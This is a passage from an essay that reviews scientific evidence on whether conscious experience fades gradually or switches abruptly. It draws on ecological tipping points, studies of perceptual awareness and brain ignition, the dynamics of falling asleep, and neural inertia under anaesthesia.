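Suppose an off cell has a brightness of 1 and an on cell 100. If 30 percent of the cells are on, the average is 30.7, although no cell is near that brightness. As TMG rises, more cells switch on and the average climbs smoothly from 1 to 100. Ozbudak and colleagues point out that someone who measured only the average would have missed the jump.

The same thing happens when systems have different thresholds. Suppose a hundred lakes each turn murky at an exact phosphorus level, and these levels are spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.25 milligrams per litre. Each increase of 0.01 turns five more lakes murky, so the average rises in a straight line. Likewise, if a hundred people each lost all experience suddenly, but at different points in the replacement of their neurons, the average vividness of their experience would decline gradually. A smooth average is therefore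 no evidence that anyone like Joe exists.

Measurements of individual cases usually reveal the jump because they form two clusters, but noise can merge the clusters. If two equally large groups each follow a bell curve of the same width, the combined graph has two peaks only when the centres are more than two standard deviations apart. The hundredfold difference in brightness between the bacteria is easily large enough to produce two peaks, but measurements of lakes and forests are much noisier.

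### How common are abrupt shifts in nature?

In 2020, ecologists looked for thresholds in 36 meta-analyses, which together contained 4,601 measured effects of pressures such as warming, fertilizer, fishing and the loss of species. In 23 of the 36, the response changed as the pressure grew. If many ecosystems had crossed a threshold, the responses should also have become more varied above it, or split into two clusters. The variation changed significantly in eight meta-analyses, but only three fitted the pattern expected of a threshold, and none showed two clusters.

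The team concluded that ecosystems mostly respond gradually, and that environmental policy shouldn't rely on finding safe limits. But when they tried their methods on simulated data with known thresholds, moderate noise made the test for two clusters fail completely, and the test for variation also soon lost most of its power. Other ecologists replied in 2021 that pooling cases with different thresholds would hide those thresholds, and that the result didn't invalidate the evidence from particular ecosystems. They added that people can manage a risk without knowing exactly where the threshold is.

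The reply seems right about what pooled data can show. The 2020 analysis gives good reason to doubt that many ecosystems share a threshold at a similar level of pressure, but it gives little evidence about whether any one of them would change suddenly.

A 2023 analysis of 902 lakes in Denmark and North America is harder to dismiss because it looked for the two states that lake theory predicts. Measurements from a single summer showed only a loose relation between nutrients and chlorophyll. When measurements were averaged over five years, nutrients accounted for more than 80 percent of the variation in chlorophyll, and the lakes showed no sign of forming two clusters. The researchers also simulated lakes with two stable states, and the clusters became clearer when they averaged over longer periods. *Consistent stoichiometric long-term relationships between nutrients and chlorophyll-a across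 shallow lakes* (2024) found a similarly gradual long-term relation in 159 shallow lakes.

The results of fish removal also count against two stable states. When managers cleared a lake by removing fish but left nutrient levels high, the water typically turned murky again within five to ten years, whereas a stable clear state would have lasted.

However, chlorophyll may be the wrong thing to measure. In Lake Veluwe, it fell soon after phosphorus did, but stirred-up sediment kept the water murky and most of the bottom bare for years. An analysis of nutrients and chlorophyll alone could have missed the hysteresis there. The results for 902 lakes are strong evidence that algae follow nutrients gradually, but weaker evidence about how plants and water clarity respond.

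More recent work often reports that abrupt changes are common, but "abrupt" doesn't always mean a jump. *Abrupt changes in algal biomass of thousands of US lakes* (2025) classified the history of chlorophyll in 24,452 lakes. It found abrupt changes in 66 percent of them, steady trends in 26 percent and no pattern in the remaining 8 percent. It counts a change as abrupt if it happens fast compared with the usual rate of change over time, even if it is temporary. A lake that turns green for one hot summer and then recovers would count, even if its algae respond smoothly to temperature.

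*Identifying fish populations prone to abrupt shifts via dynamical footprint analysis* (2025) also treats abrupt shifts in the productivity of fish populations as common, and looks for ways to identify vulnerable populations without assuming a particular mechanism. *Evolution shapes ecosystem resilience through spatial self-organization* (2026) cites evidence of abrupt shifts in about half of the world's drylands. These shifts are puzzling if, as one theory holds, dryland vegetation avoids collapse by forming patches that adjust one at a time. In the study's simulations, about 54 percent of transitions still involved an abrupt loss of at least half the plant mass, and rapid evolution and variable rainfall made such losses more likely.

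Thresholds are probably much more common in some ecosystems than in others. *Ecological thresholds and transformations due to climate change* (2025) describes them as ubiquitous in some and hard to detect in others. Whether a change is gradual or sudden also depends on scale. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) explains that different parts of an ecosystem can react to the same change at different times, and that one part can then tip another. If the parts have little effect on one another, a large ecosystem can change gradually even though every patch of it changes suddenly.

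## Seeing or missing a faint stimulus

A sound in a noisy room can be so faint that someone hears it on some occasions and misses it on others. If an experimenter makes it slightly louder, the listener hears it nearly every time. The control parameter is the strength of the stimulus, and psychologists disagree about whether a listener's experience jumps as the strength increases or passes through every degree of faintness. (The listeners are awake throughout, so the question is what they perceive, not whether they are conscious at all.)

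Experimenters can ask people what they perceived and record their brain activity, but they can't measure the experience itself. There are therefore three separate claims to test: that reports are all-or-none, that brain activity is, and that experience is. None of these claims implies the others. People might report a graded experience as simply seen or unseen, and a sudden burst of brain activity might reflect a decision about what to answer.

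### Missed words and missed vowels

When people look for two targets in a rapid stream of items, they often miss the second if it appears within about half a second of the first. Psychologists call this lapse the *attentional blink*. Sergent and Dehaene (2004), in *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, asked participants to rate the visibility of target words on a continuous scale, but the ratings clustered at the two ends. Participants either identified a word shown during the blink just as well as one shown outside it, or didn't detect it at all.

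In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing independent of report* (2021), Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues looked for the same split in brain activity. They played 20 people French vowels in continuous noise and recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Each vowel lasted a fifth of a second and was played at one of five loudness levels relative to the noise. In one session, participants named the vowel after each trial and rated how audible it was on an 11-point scale.

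An average over many trials can't show whether activity splits, for the same reason that it hid the switch in bacteria. The team therefore looked at how much activity varied between trials with the same sound. Suppose that a share *p* of trials are in a high state and the rest in a low one, that the two states are a distance *D* apart, and that trials within each state vary with standard deviation *s*. The variance across all trials is then

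*s*² + *p*(1 − *p*)*D*².

The second term is zero when listeners always or never hear the sound, and largest when they hear it half the time. If *D* is three times *s*, the standard deviation rises from *s* to 1.8*s* at that halfway point and then falls again. If activity instead follows a smooth curve, with the same scatter around it at every loudness, the standard deviation doesn't peak.

The audibility ratings showed this peak in every participant. Near the threshold, they formed two clusters, one around zero and one above the middle of the scale. Brain activity showed no split at first and was generally stronger for louder sounds. But from about 250 to 700 milliseconds after the sound, the two-state model fitted better than the smooth curve. Sergent and colleagues fitted the model without using any reports, yet they could predict from a trial's state whether the participant would report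 hearing the vowel. Given a random heard trial and a random unheard one, their method would rank the heard trial higher more than three times in four.

In another session, the same people heard the same sounds but had no task to do with them. Between sounds they did unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic, and sometimes answered a question about what was on their minds. They answered that it was the sound 19 percent of the time. Brain activity still split after about 300 milliseconds, and this activity predicted their answers too. But the P300, a brain wave that some researchers had taken as a sign of conscious perception, disappeared. Sergent and colleagues concluded that the P300 reflects decisions about the task, while the remaining split reflects perception.

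This is strong evidence that the need to report doesn't create the split. The samples were small, but seven more people who did only the session without a task showed similar activity, as did five who heard pure tones instead of vowels. Activity on heard trials also increased with loudness. So even in the two-state model, activity can vary among heard sounds, and the jump skips only the levels between silence and the faintest heard sound.

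Two clusters could also appear without a jump if activity depends on the incoming signal through a smooth but very steep curve, and random noise shifts the signal from one trial to the next. If the curve rises from 10 to 90 percent of its height over a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, only about 8 percent of trials at the threshold fall in that range. The rest cluster near the two ends, although every intermediate value is possible. Sergent and colleagues tested a smooth model that instead added the noise after the curve. Their results therefore show that intermediate activity is rare at this stage, but don't rule out a smooth, steep curve.

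### How activity could ignite

We would have better reason to believe in a jump if a theory explained how the split arises. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of a stimulus when the brain broadcasts information about it to a wide network of areas. These areas excite one another, so once activity is strong enough, it sustains itself and spreads suddenly across frontal and parietal cortex for a few hundred milliseconds. Researchers call this *ignition*. In early sensory areas, activity instead increases roughly in proportion to the strength of the stimulus, whether or not the person detects it.

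Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues simulated ignition in a model of the macaque cortex in *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access* (2025). The model has 40 areas, with connections based on anatomical tracing. Each area has two groups of excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more active, and one group of inhibitory neurons, which make them less active.

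The excitatory neurons in an area also excite one another, which is called recurrent excitation. The Transmitter's *The missing half of the neurodynamical systems theory* describes how a simple circuit changes as these connections get stronger. When they are weak, any extra activity dies away after the input stops. Above a certain strength, a bifurcation creates a self-sustaining active state alongside the resting state. A brief input can then switch the circuit on, and another can switch it off. If the connections are stronger still, the resting state disappears unless something else, such as more inhibition, preserves it. The bacteria that take up TMG contain the same kind of feedback loop.

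To simulate a faint flash, Klatzmann and colleagues injected a small current into the model's primary visual cortex for 50 milliseconds. Activity there rose roughly in proportion to the current and soon faded. In many frontal and parietal areas, activity either climbed to about 40 impulses per second and stayed high or fell back to near its resting level. The same current could have either result, depending on random noise. The proportion of detections rose along an S-shaped curve as the current increased, as it does in experiments with monkeys and people.

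They used a simpler circuit, with one excitatory and one inhibitory group, to find out why. Without a stimulus, excitatory activity has settled states near 0 and 0.5, with a tipping point at about 0.2. The stimulus removes the low state and the tipping point, so activity starts to climb towards the high state. When the stimulus stops, both reappear. If activity has already passed 0.2, it continues to the high state and the model detects the stimulus. If not, it returns to rest. A stronger stimulus makes activity more likely to pass 0.2 before the stimulus stops.

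The bifurcation therefore occurs as the input rises or falls, and the result depends on the level activity has reached when the stimulus stops. Without noise, an exact stimulus strength would separate hits from misses. If activity were almost exactly at the tipping point when the stimulus stopped, it would linger there, but its distance from that point would grow by a constant factor in each unit of time. If that distance grew tenfold every 50 milliseconds, an experimenter who adjusted the stimulus ten times more finely would prolong the intermediate activity by only another 50 milliseconds. Activity at any moment still depends continuously on the stimulus, as Chalmers's footnote requires, but lasting intermediate activity would need an almost impossibly exact stimulus and very little noise.

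The model reproduces several findings from real brains. Its visual and frontal activity resembles recordings from monkeys doing a similar detection task. Across trials, its activity forms one cluster at first and two later, as in the experiment with vowels, although the split comes after about 100 milliseconds instead of 250. Its activity patterns also change quickly at first and then stabilize, as researchers have found in people.

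Not all of this is independent support, because Klatzmann and colleagues deliberately fitted the model to have two states in one frontal area. With other settings, activity died away everywhere or stayed high throughout the cortex. Two other results are more impressive. The connections then produced the same behaviour in about 17 areas, and the model correctly predicted how receptors are distributed. In the model, fast AMPA receptors carry signals up from the sensory areas, while slower NMDA receptors help sustain activity. The model worked only if the share of NMDA receptors was higher in sensory areas than in frontal and parietal ones. Some earlier work had suggested the opposite, but measurements from macaque brains matched the prediction.

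The model omits the layers of the cortex, the delays along nerve fibres and all brain structures outside the cortex. Klatzmann and colleagues also acknowledge that ignition might turn out not to be a sign of conscious perception. The model could then still explain the brain activity, but not experience. So it supports the claim that brain activity jumps, and it offers a plausible mechanism for the jump, but the claim that experience also jumps depends on workspace theory.

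### Brief glimpses

Many psychologists think people can be more or less aware of a stimulus. Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard introduced the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which gives people four descriptions to choose from. In one version, the choices for how well they saw a scene are "not at all clearly", "brief glimpse", "fairly clearly" and "absolutely clearly". If perception were all-or-none, people should rarely choose the middle answers. *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?* (Overgaard, Rote and colleagues, 2006) challenged Sergent and Dehaene's conclusion and compared different ways of reporting during a visual task.

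The evidence from the attentional blink can also be interpreted another way. In one experiment, people watched a stream of coloured circles containing two squares and reported the colours of the squares. The researchers divided answers about the second square into nearly correct answers and random guesses. During the blink, guesses seemed to increase while the spread of the nearly correct answers hardly changed, so the researchers concluded that awareness was all-or-none. But *Theory of Neural Coding Predicts an Upper Bound on Estimates of Memory Variability* points out that this spread was already close to the largest value the method could produce, so a weaker signal could hardly increase it and would look like extra guessing.

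*Perceptual Awareness Occurs Along a Graded Continuum* supports this interpretation with data from 112 adults on four kinds of task, including the attentional blink and *backward masking*, in which a second image follows so quickly that it makes the first hard to see. A model with a single scale of signal strength accounted for the answers in all four. It also fitted data from earlier studies better than the all-or-none models those studies had used. This seriously weakens the case for all-or-none perception that rests on patterns of errors. But a model of errors describes the information people can use in their answers, which might include information they don't experience.

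In *Consciousness as a graded and an all-or-none phenomenon*, Windey and Cleeremans (2015) propose that perception can be graded or all-or-none, depending on the level of processing. They expect awareness to be more graded when a task concerns a simple feature such as colour, and closer to all-or-none when it concerns meaning. In experiments with masked stimuli, people's awareness was more graded when they judged colour than when they judged number. The proposal could explain why Sergent and Dehaene found such a clear division with words. It fits the later hearing experiment less well, because brain activity split even for pure tones that differed only in pitch, though only five people heard those tones.

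The *partial awareness hypothesis* offers a different reconciliation, proposing that people can become aware of a word's colour, shape and meaning separately. If each feature appeared suddenly at its own threshold, overall awareness would seem gradual, as would the average murkiness of a hundred lakes that each turned murky suddenly at a different threshold. But unlike the lakes, the features belong to one person's experience, so someone who sees a word's colour but not its meaning has an intermediate experience of the word.

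Attention also affects how gradual perception seems. Kumar and Srinivasan (2026), in *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load*, showed people faint photographs behind a ring of letters for a tenth of a second. Participants had to find an X or an N in the ring, say whether the scene was indoors or outdoors, and rate how clearly they saw it. The average rating rose from 10 to 90 percent of its range over about 8 percentage points of contrast when the other letters were all Os, and over about 13 points when they were mixed, which made the search harder.

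A shallower average curve could come from more graded individual experiences or from a threshold that varied more between trials. Kumar and Srinivasan also counted the individual ratings and found that "brief glimpse" was especially common at intermediate contrasts and more common during the harder search. People were therefore using the middle of the scale, so the gradual average wasn't just a mixture of answers from the two ends.

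The meaning of those answers is less certain. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* criticizes the Perceptual Awareness Scale because its original wording mainly concerns whether people detected something. It adds that Ramsøy and Overgaard first had people rate colour, shape and position separately, whereas a single rating for "the stimulus" doesn't show which aspect someone saw. Someone who clearly saw one feature and missed the rest might reasonably choose "brief glimpse".

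### How a question can create a threshold

Reports of an experience can also look more all-or-none than the experience itself. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, Jungerius and colleagues (2026), in *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience*, showed 505 people dim striped patches for 25 milliseconds. On some trials nothing appeared. Participants either said whether a patch was present or turned a mouse wheel until a second patch matched the contrast they had seen. In the first two experiments, they didn't know which task to do until the patch had gone.

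The team then tried to change people's answers. In one condition, patches appeared on 90 percent of trials, and in another, people lost five points for missing a patch but only one for a false alarm. Both conditions made people say "present" more often and set the matching patch to zero contrast less often, but hardly changed the contrast they chose when it wasn't zero. When a small dot appeared next to the patch's location, however, people matched the patch with a higher contrast.

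Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues concluded that people had first decided whether a patch was present, and matched its contrast only if the evidence passed a "hurdle". A third experiment left out the present-or-absent task. How often patches appeared no longer affected the matches, but the dot still did. So the task had led people to apply a threshold to otherwise graded answers, even when they didn't have to say whether a patch was present.

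The instructions in the vowel experiment may have affected its ratings in a similar way. Sergent and colleagues told participants to use the left half of the audibility scale if they doubted that a vowel was present and the right half if they were certain. Some of the gap between the two clusters of ratings may therefore come from participants deciding whether a vowel was present. That decision doesn't explain the split in brain activity during the session without a task, so that session is much better evidence than the ratings.

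Psychologists also disagree about what people mean when they answer "no experience". In one study, punishments changed how people used awareness ratings, and the researchers warned that "no experience" might include very weak experiences. *Comment on 'Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness'* defends the ratings, replying that this concern is old and had not led its authors to dismiss them. If the concern is justified, an apparent jump from nothing to a glimpse could partly reflect how much people think they must see before they report an experience.

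### Is ignition a sign of experience?

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment that tested the link between ignition and experience, though with stimuli that were easy to see. The Cogitate Consortium compared workspace theory with *integrated information theory*, which holds that consciousness depends on how a network influences itself and arises mainly towards the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions in advance, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. Chalmers is a co-author.

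The 256 participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared, because seeing a blank screen is also a new experience. Electrodes inside the brains of patients with epilepsy gave the clearest test. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 recorded a response when the picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts. The same analysis found such pairs in visual areas, so the method could detect them.

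Other results were mixed. The consortium could tell from prefrontal activity whether someone was looking at a face or an object, even when the difference didn't matter for the task. But they found no sign there of which face or object it was, and only weak, doubtful evidence of which way a face was turned. An exploratory analysis found brief connections between prefrontal and visual areas at the time workspace theory predicted. Integrated information theory also failed a central test, because the lasting synchrony it predicted at the back of the brain didn't appear. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that the consortium declined to give a verdict and that supporters of workspace theory have published their own interpretation.

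These results make it harder to treat ignition as a measure of experience. When a picture vanished, people's experience clearly changed, but the expected prefrontal burst was missing. If experience can change without ignition, ignition could also be sudden while experience changes gradually. Because every picture was clearly visible, the results don't show whether perception is all-or-none near the threshold, and they don't contradict the split that Sergent and colleagues found.

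The claim that experience itself is all-or-none therefore has the weakest support of the three. The best evidence for it is that brain activity split in two even when people had no task, and that this activity predicted when a sound was on someone's mind. But what was on their mind was also known only from their reports, and they had no way to report that the sound was only faintly there. Even if experience jumps at this threshold, heard and unheard sounds produce different brain activity, and Chalmers's series allows no such difference.

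## Falling asleep and going under anaesthesia

People who fall asleep or go under anaesthesia can lose nearly all of their experience, which brings them closer to Robot than people who miss a faint sound while awake. Falling asleep was also Chalmers's everyday example of gradual fading, though he makes an exception for a drowsy person who starts to dream and then very likely has intense experiences.

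The neuroscientist Nir Grossman describes falling asleep as "a bifurcation, not a gradual process" in *Scientists uncover how the brain falls asleep*, an announcement from UKRI, Britain's research funding agency. He bases this on a study of brain recordings from more than a thousand people.

### A distance from sleep

Li, Ilina and colleagues (2025), in *Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic*, analysed EEGs recorded at home from 1,011 people with an average age of 69. An EEG records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The researchers cut the period before sleep into overlapping six-second pieces and calculated 50 features of each, such as the strength of slow and fast waves and how predictable the signal was. They expressed each feature in standard deviations so that all 50 had the same scale.

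They counted a person as asleep from the start of the first full minute of stage N2, a stage that most researchers accept as definite sleep. The median features over the next ten minutes served as that person's sleep point. If *x*₁ to *x*₅₀ are the differences between a six-second piece and the sleep point, the distance from sleep is

*s* = √(*x*₁² + *x*₂² + … + *x*₅₀²).

On average, this distance stayed fairly level until about ten minutes before sleep and then dropped steeply. In the last few minutes, the features changed no faster than before, but their changes led towards the sleep point. Earlier in the night, their changes had mostly led neither towards it nor away from it.

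Li and colleagues fitted the average with the curve of a system that goes through a fold bifurcation, like the vividness model. The curve accounted for 96 percent of the variation and placed the tipping point 4.5 minutes before sleep, when standard scoring still classed 94 percent of the people as awake. It fitted individual recordings less closely. Among 603 people who went on to sleep steadily, it accounted for 69 percent of the variation on average, and the tipping point came about two minutes before sleep, with a standard deviation of two and a half minutes. Fluctuations in the distance also became larger and lasted longer before the tipping point, the same sign of slowing recovery seen in the yeast populations.

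The team then tried to predict the process in 36 younger people, who spent a total of 267 nights in a laboratory. Using the sleep point from one of a person's nights, they could calculate the distance on other nights in real time. These distances matched the ones they calculated afterwards with a cosine similarity of 0.95, where 1 means that two curves have the same shape.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because any two curves that stay positive tend to score highly. If the true distance stayed level for 32 minutes and then fell steadily to zero over ten, a prediction that it never falls would score 0.96. The timing of the tipping point is a much better test. Predictions from a single night were on average 0.8 minutes late compared with a curve fitted afterwards, with a standard deviation of 2.1 minutes. This is a good result, given that people took 42 minutes on average to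 fall asleep and varied widely. But the method gave no valid prediction in 13 percent of cases, and on some nights a person crossed the critical distance, drifted back and crossed it again.

### Fast, but perhaps not a jump

A steep drop over time isn't enough to show a bifurcation. Nobody controlled or measured whatever pushes a brain towards sleep. If that pressure builds over the evening and the EEG responds to it along a steep but continuous curve, the distance will also drop within minutes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare their model with any alternative. They did check that their method doesn't produce a drop wherever they look for one. When they set sleep onset halfway through the wait, the bifurcation pattern disappeared. Slowing recovery suggests a bifurcation, but it also occurs before changes without a jump.

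The brain circuit that controls sleep gives an independent reason to expect a fold bifurcation. Some groups of neurons deep in the brain promote wakefulness, others promote sleep, and each inhibits the other. Whichever is more active suppresses the other and so receives less inhibition itself. As the pressure to sleep grows, the sleep-promoting group eventually overcomes the inhibition, and the brain switches from wakefulness to sleep. Earlier models of this circuit had predicted a fold bifurcation, and Li and colleagues offer the first evidence of one in people falling asleep.

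Hysteresis would be stronger evidence. If waking is also a fold bifurcation, a person's EEG just after waking should be closer to sleep than it was at bedtime. Li and colleagues suggest that this hysteresis could explain *sleep inertia*, the grogginess people feel on waking, but they leave the test to future studies.

Experience could fade gradually even if falling asleep were a true bifurcation. The EEG takes minutes to cross from one state to the other, passing through intermediate values. The back of the brain also crosses before the front, by nearly a minute in individual recordings. If experience follows the EEG, a sleeper has a few minutes of intermediate experience, roughly as Chalmers described. Grossman's contrast between a bifurcation and a gradual process is therefore too sharp, since a sleeper can pass through states the brain couldn't settle in.

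### Two models of an anaesthetic

In anaesthesia, the control parameter is the concentration of a drug, which the anaesthetist can raise and lower. After 20 years as an anaesthetist, Jamie Sleigh had noticed that patients go under abruptly, as if a switch had flipped in the brain. In *Modelling General Anaesthesia as a First-Order Phase Transition in the Cortex*, Steyn-Ross, Steyn-Ross and Sleigh (2004) compare this change with water freezing.

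Propofol, a common anaesthetic, makes the signals from inhibitory neurons last longer. The model represents this by a factor *λ*, which multiplies their duration. It averages over a patch of about 100,000 neurons, and in simplified form the voltage of the excitatory neurons settles where

voltage = resting voltage + excitation − *λ* × inhibition.

Excitation and inhibition depend in turn on how fast the neurons fire, which rises with their voltage along an S-shaped curve. As in the model of ignition, the cortex can sustain either high or low activity when *λ* is between about 0.3 and 1.53. If the drug raises *λ* above 1.53, the high-activity state disappears and the cortex drops into the low-activity one, a drop that Steyn-Ross and colleagues identify with loss of consciousness. The cortex stays in that state until *λ* falls to about 0.3.

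These numbers are hard to take literally. A *λ* of 1 leaves the inhibitory signals at their normal length, so a patient with none of the drug left would still have a *λ* well above the level at which the model predicts waking. Steyn-Ross and colleagues instead place normal consciousness near 0.3, assuming that *λ* is proportional to the drug concentration. The model can illustrate how a gap between going under and waking might arise, but it is little help in estimating how wide that gap should be.

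The model also predicts that the EEG will fluctuate more strongly and more slowly near both thresholds. Anaesthetists already knew that brain activity surges as patients go under and again as they come round, and the model offered an explanation for why a drug that suppresses activity would have this odd effect. But the surge doesn't show that the brain jumps, because Ingo Bojak and David Liley produced similar surges in a model that moves smoothly from wakefulness to anaesthesia and back along the same path (Hutt, 2013, *General anaesthesia*). In real patients the surge also moves from higher frequencies to lower ones, which slowing near a threshold doesn't fully explain.

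Another model starts from the same effect of the drug and has a bifurcation without a jump. Hou, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *A Mechanistic Neural Field Theory of How Anesthesia Suppresses Consciousness*, describe a population of neurons by its *synaptic drive*, a running total of its firing in which older activity counts for less. If *E* and *I* are the average drives of excitatory and inhibitory neurons,

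d*E*/d*t* = *f*(*aE* − *bI* + *v*) − *E*/*τ*₁
d*I*/d*t* = *f*(*cE* − *dI* + *w*) − *I*/*τ*₂.

Here *f* is an S-shaped curve, *a* to *d* are connection strengths, and *v* and *w* are inputs from elsewhere. The last term in each equation makes old activity fade. The drug lengthens *τ*₂, so inhibition fades more slowly.

For the values Hou and colleagues chose, these equations have a single fixed point at every dose, and it moves continuously as the dose changes. Without the drug, the fixed point is stable and excitatory activity is high. At a moderate dose, it becomes unstable and activity swings up and down around it, a change called a *Hopf bifurcation*. At a higher dose, the swings stop and activity settles at a low level, which approaches zero as the dose rises further. The swings start and stop at sharp thresholds. Hou and colleagues suggest that a patient at a moderate dose might respond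 at the top of a swing and not at the bottom.

The drug's known effect on single neurons doesn't determine whether a brain changes state suddenly. An experiment can distinguish the two models by testing for hysteresis, which only the model with two stable states implies.

### Waking at a lower dose

Friedman, Sun and colleagues (2010), in *A Conserved Behavioral State Barrier Impedes Transitions between Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness and Wakefulness*, looked for hysteresis in mice and fruit flies. They raised the concentration of an anaesthetic gas in steps and then lowered it. A mouse counted as anaesthetized when it no longer turned itself upright from its back, and a fly when it stopped moving for at least five minutes. The figures below are the gas concentrations at the midpoints of the resulting curves, as percentages of the air.

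| Animals | Gas | Going under | Coming round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mice | halothane | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Normal mice | isoflurane | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Mice without noradrenaline | isoflurane | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| The same strain, with noradrenaline restored in the brain | isoflurane | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Normal flies | halothane | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Normal flies | isoflurane | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Flies with a *Shaker* mutation | isoflurane | 0.49 | 0.47 |

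At 0.4 percent halothane, most mice would be awake if the concentration had been rising and anaesthetized if it had been falling. Friedman and colleagues call this resistance to changing state *neural inertia*. The difference between the concentrations for going under and waking up ranges from nearly threefold for halothane in mice to about 8 percent for isoflurane.

The animals also regained consciousness much less uniformly than they lost it. Judging by the steepness of the halothane curves, a 15 percent rise in concentration increases the share of mice anaesthetized from 10 to 90 percent. Reversing that change takes more than a threefold fall in concentration. Friedman and colleagues think this may show that a brain can lose consciousness more easily than it can restore it. But the curves describe populations, so they also reflect differences between individual mice.

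*Characterization of Phase Transition in the Thalamocortical System* reports that individual animals also lost consciousness at a higher concentration than the one at which they recovered it. *Electroencephalographic Evidence for Individual Neural Inertia in Mice That Decreases With Time* found that this gap shrinks over time. If the brain jumped between two perfectly stable states, the gap would persist indefinitely. We would expect it to shrink if random activity occasionally carried the brain from one state to the other, or if the brain had only one settled state and approached it slowly.

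### The drug takes time to arrive

The gap is usually explained by the drug's delay in reaching the brain, rather than by the brain's resistance. Anaesthetists normally measure a drug in the blood, and according to Hutt it takes two to four minutes to reach its targets in the brain. Suppose that a patient is unconscious whenever the brain contains more than 3 milligrams of a drug per litre, and that the brain lags three minutes behind the blood. If the concentration in the blood rises by 0.5 milligrams per litre each minute, it will have reached 4.5 when the patient goes under. If it later falls at the same rate, it will be down to 1.5 when they wake. The patient seems to wake at a third of the concentration that put them under, although the concentration in the brain is the same both times. If the blood concentration changed at a tenth of the speed, it would be 3.15 when the patient went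 under and 2.85 when they woke.

A delay therefore produces a gap that disappears if the dose changes slowly enough. Steyn-Ross and colleagues tried to correct for the delay in recordings from a patient given propofol. After they allowed for two minutes, the surge in brain activity still came at 7 to 8 milligrams per litre as the patient went under and at 1.5 to 3 as the patient came round. A longer delay, within Hutt's range, would explain some of the remaining difference.

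In the standard correction, researchers choose the delay in their models so that the two curves coincide. This assumes that the brain has no hysteresis of its own. Hutt points out that if the brain does have hysteresis, the correction may remove it from the results.

Friedman and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring the gas inside the brains of their mice. The concentration was still higher at the midpoint for going under than at the midpoint for coming round. The gap was far wider in mutant mice that couldn't make noradrenaline, a chemical that promotes wakefulness, and restoring noradrenaline in the brain alone closed most of it. In flies, the *Shaker* mutation, which reduces sleep, almost eliminated the gap. For a delay to explain these results, genes involved in sleep and arousal would also have to change how quickly the gas leaves the brain, and there was no obvious sign that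 they did. Researchers have also found similar effects in slices of rodent cortex. *Investigating paradoxical hysteresis effects in the mouse neocortical slice model* used slices to study hysteresis separately from the transport of the drug between blood and brain.

The human evidence is weaker, because nobody can measure the drug inside a volunteer's brain in this way. Kuizenga, Colin and colleagues (2018), in *Test of neural inertia in humans during general anaesthesia*, anaesthetized 36 healthy volunteers four times each, using propofol or the gas sevoflurane, with or without an opioid. They raised and lowered the doses in steps. Whether they detected neural inertia depended partly on which response they took as the sign that someone had gone under. In another experiment, people lost responsiveness at higher propofol levels than when they regained it, but the researchers warned that seven-minute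 steps might have been too short for the drug to even out between blood and brain.

*Differences between natural sleep and the anesthetic state* treats neural inertia as settled. It cites work by Katie Warnaby and colleagues, who found that slow brain waves persisted as people came round, even at very low doses. But Absalom, Struys and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting neural inertia*, note that some human studies find hysteresis and others don't. There is good evidence for neural inertia in mice and flies, but the question is still open in humans.

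### Unresponsive is not the same as unconscious

The animal experiments measured whether mice turned over and flies moved. In *Take Off, Landing, and Fly Anesthesia*, Sanders and Maze (2013) distinguish several effects of anaesthetics. A patient can be unconscious, cut off from their surroundings, unresponsive, unable to form memories, or free of pain, and one of these doesn't guarantee the others. A dreaming person has experiences but doesn't answer questions. A patient given a muscle relaxant may be fully awake but unable to move. Anaesthetists can check for this by keeping the relaxant out of one arm and asking the patient to move it, but a patient who doesn't move it may still be having experiences. A patient who later reports no experiences may have forgotten them.

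Sanders and Maze think unresponsiveness is sensible to study because researchers can observe it in many species. It is a less certain guide to when experience returns. *The Inert Brain* proposes that neural inertia is a form of sleep inertia. Groggy people are conscious but slow to react. If grogginess keeps a mouse on its back, the mouse's experience could return some time before it turns over, and the gap in responsiveness would be wider than any gap in experience.

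A different problem with EEG patterns is that they don't directly measure experience. Li and colleagues measured how closely a person's brain activity resembled their own sleep, but didn't ask what they were experiencing. If a dream began in the final minutes before sleep, the measured distance from sleep could keep falling while experience became more vivid. Drugs further weaken the link between EEG and experience. Hutt describes a form of anaesthesia, produced by ketamine, with an active EEG like that of the sleep stage in which people have most of their vivid dreams. *Characterization of Phase Transition in the Thalamocortical System* infers vigilance from a brain rhythm and states that this is an assumption.

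Even if experience vanishes suddenly when a patient goes under, the patient's brain is working differently by then. Propofol has lengthened the signals between neurons, the neurons are firing less, and the patient no longer reacts to a scalpel. Sleep also changes the activity of whole populations of neurons, and the sleeper stops responding to quiet sounds. Chalmers therefore requires functional isomorphs to be in corresponding states. Otherwise, his sleeping twin might count as his isomorph despite having very different experiences. By contrast, Joe, halfway through having his neurons replaced, would answer an anaesthetist's questions as promptly as the original person.

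## Vague boundaries: a sentence written ever more faintly

If someone takes grains from a heap of wheat one at a time, eventually there is no heap. Removing any one grain doesn't cause a sudden collapse, unlike the last cut to a rope. The heap ends because of what the word "heap" means, and no physical process needs to change suddenly. Mogensen, who rejects the bifurcation model of vividness, thinks experience could end in a similar way as chips replace neurons.

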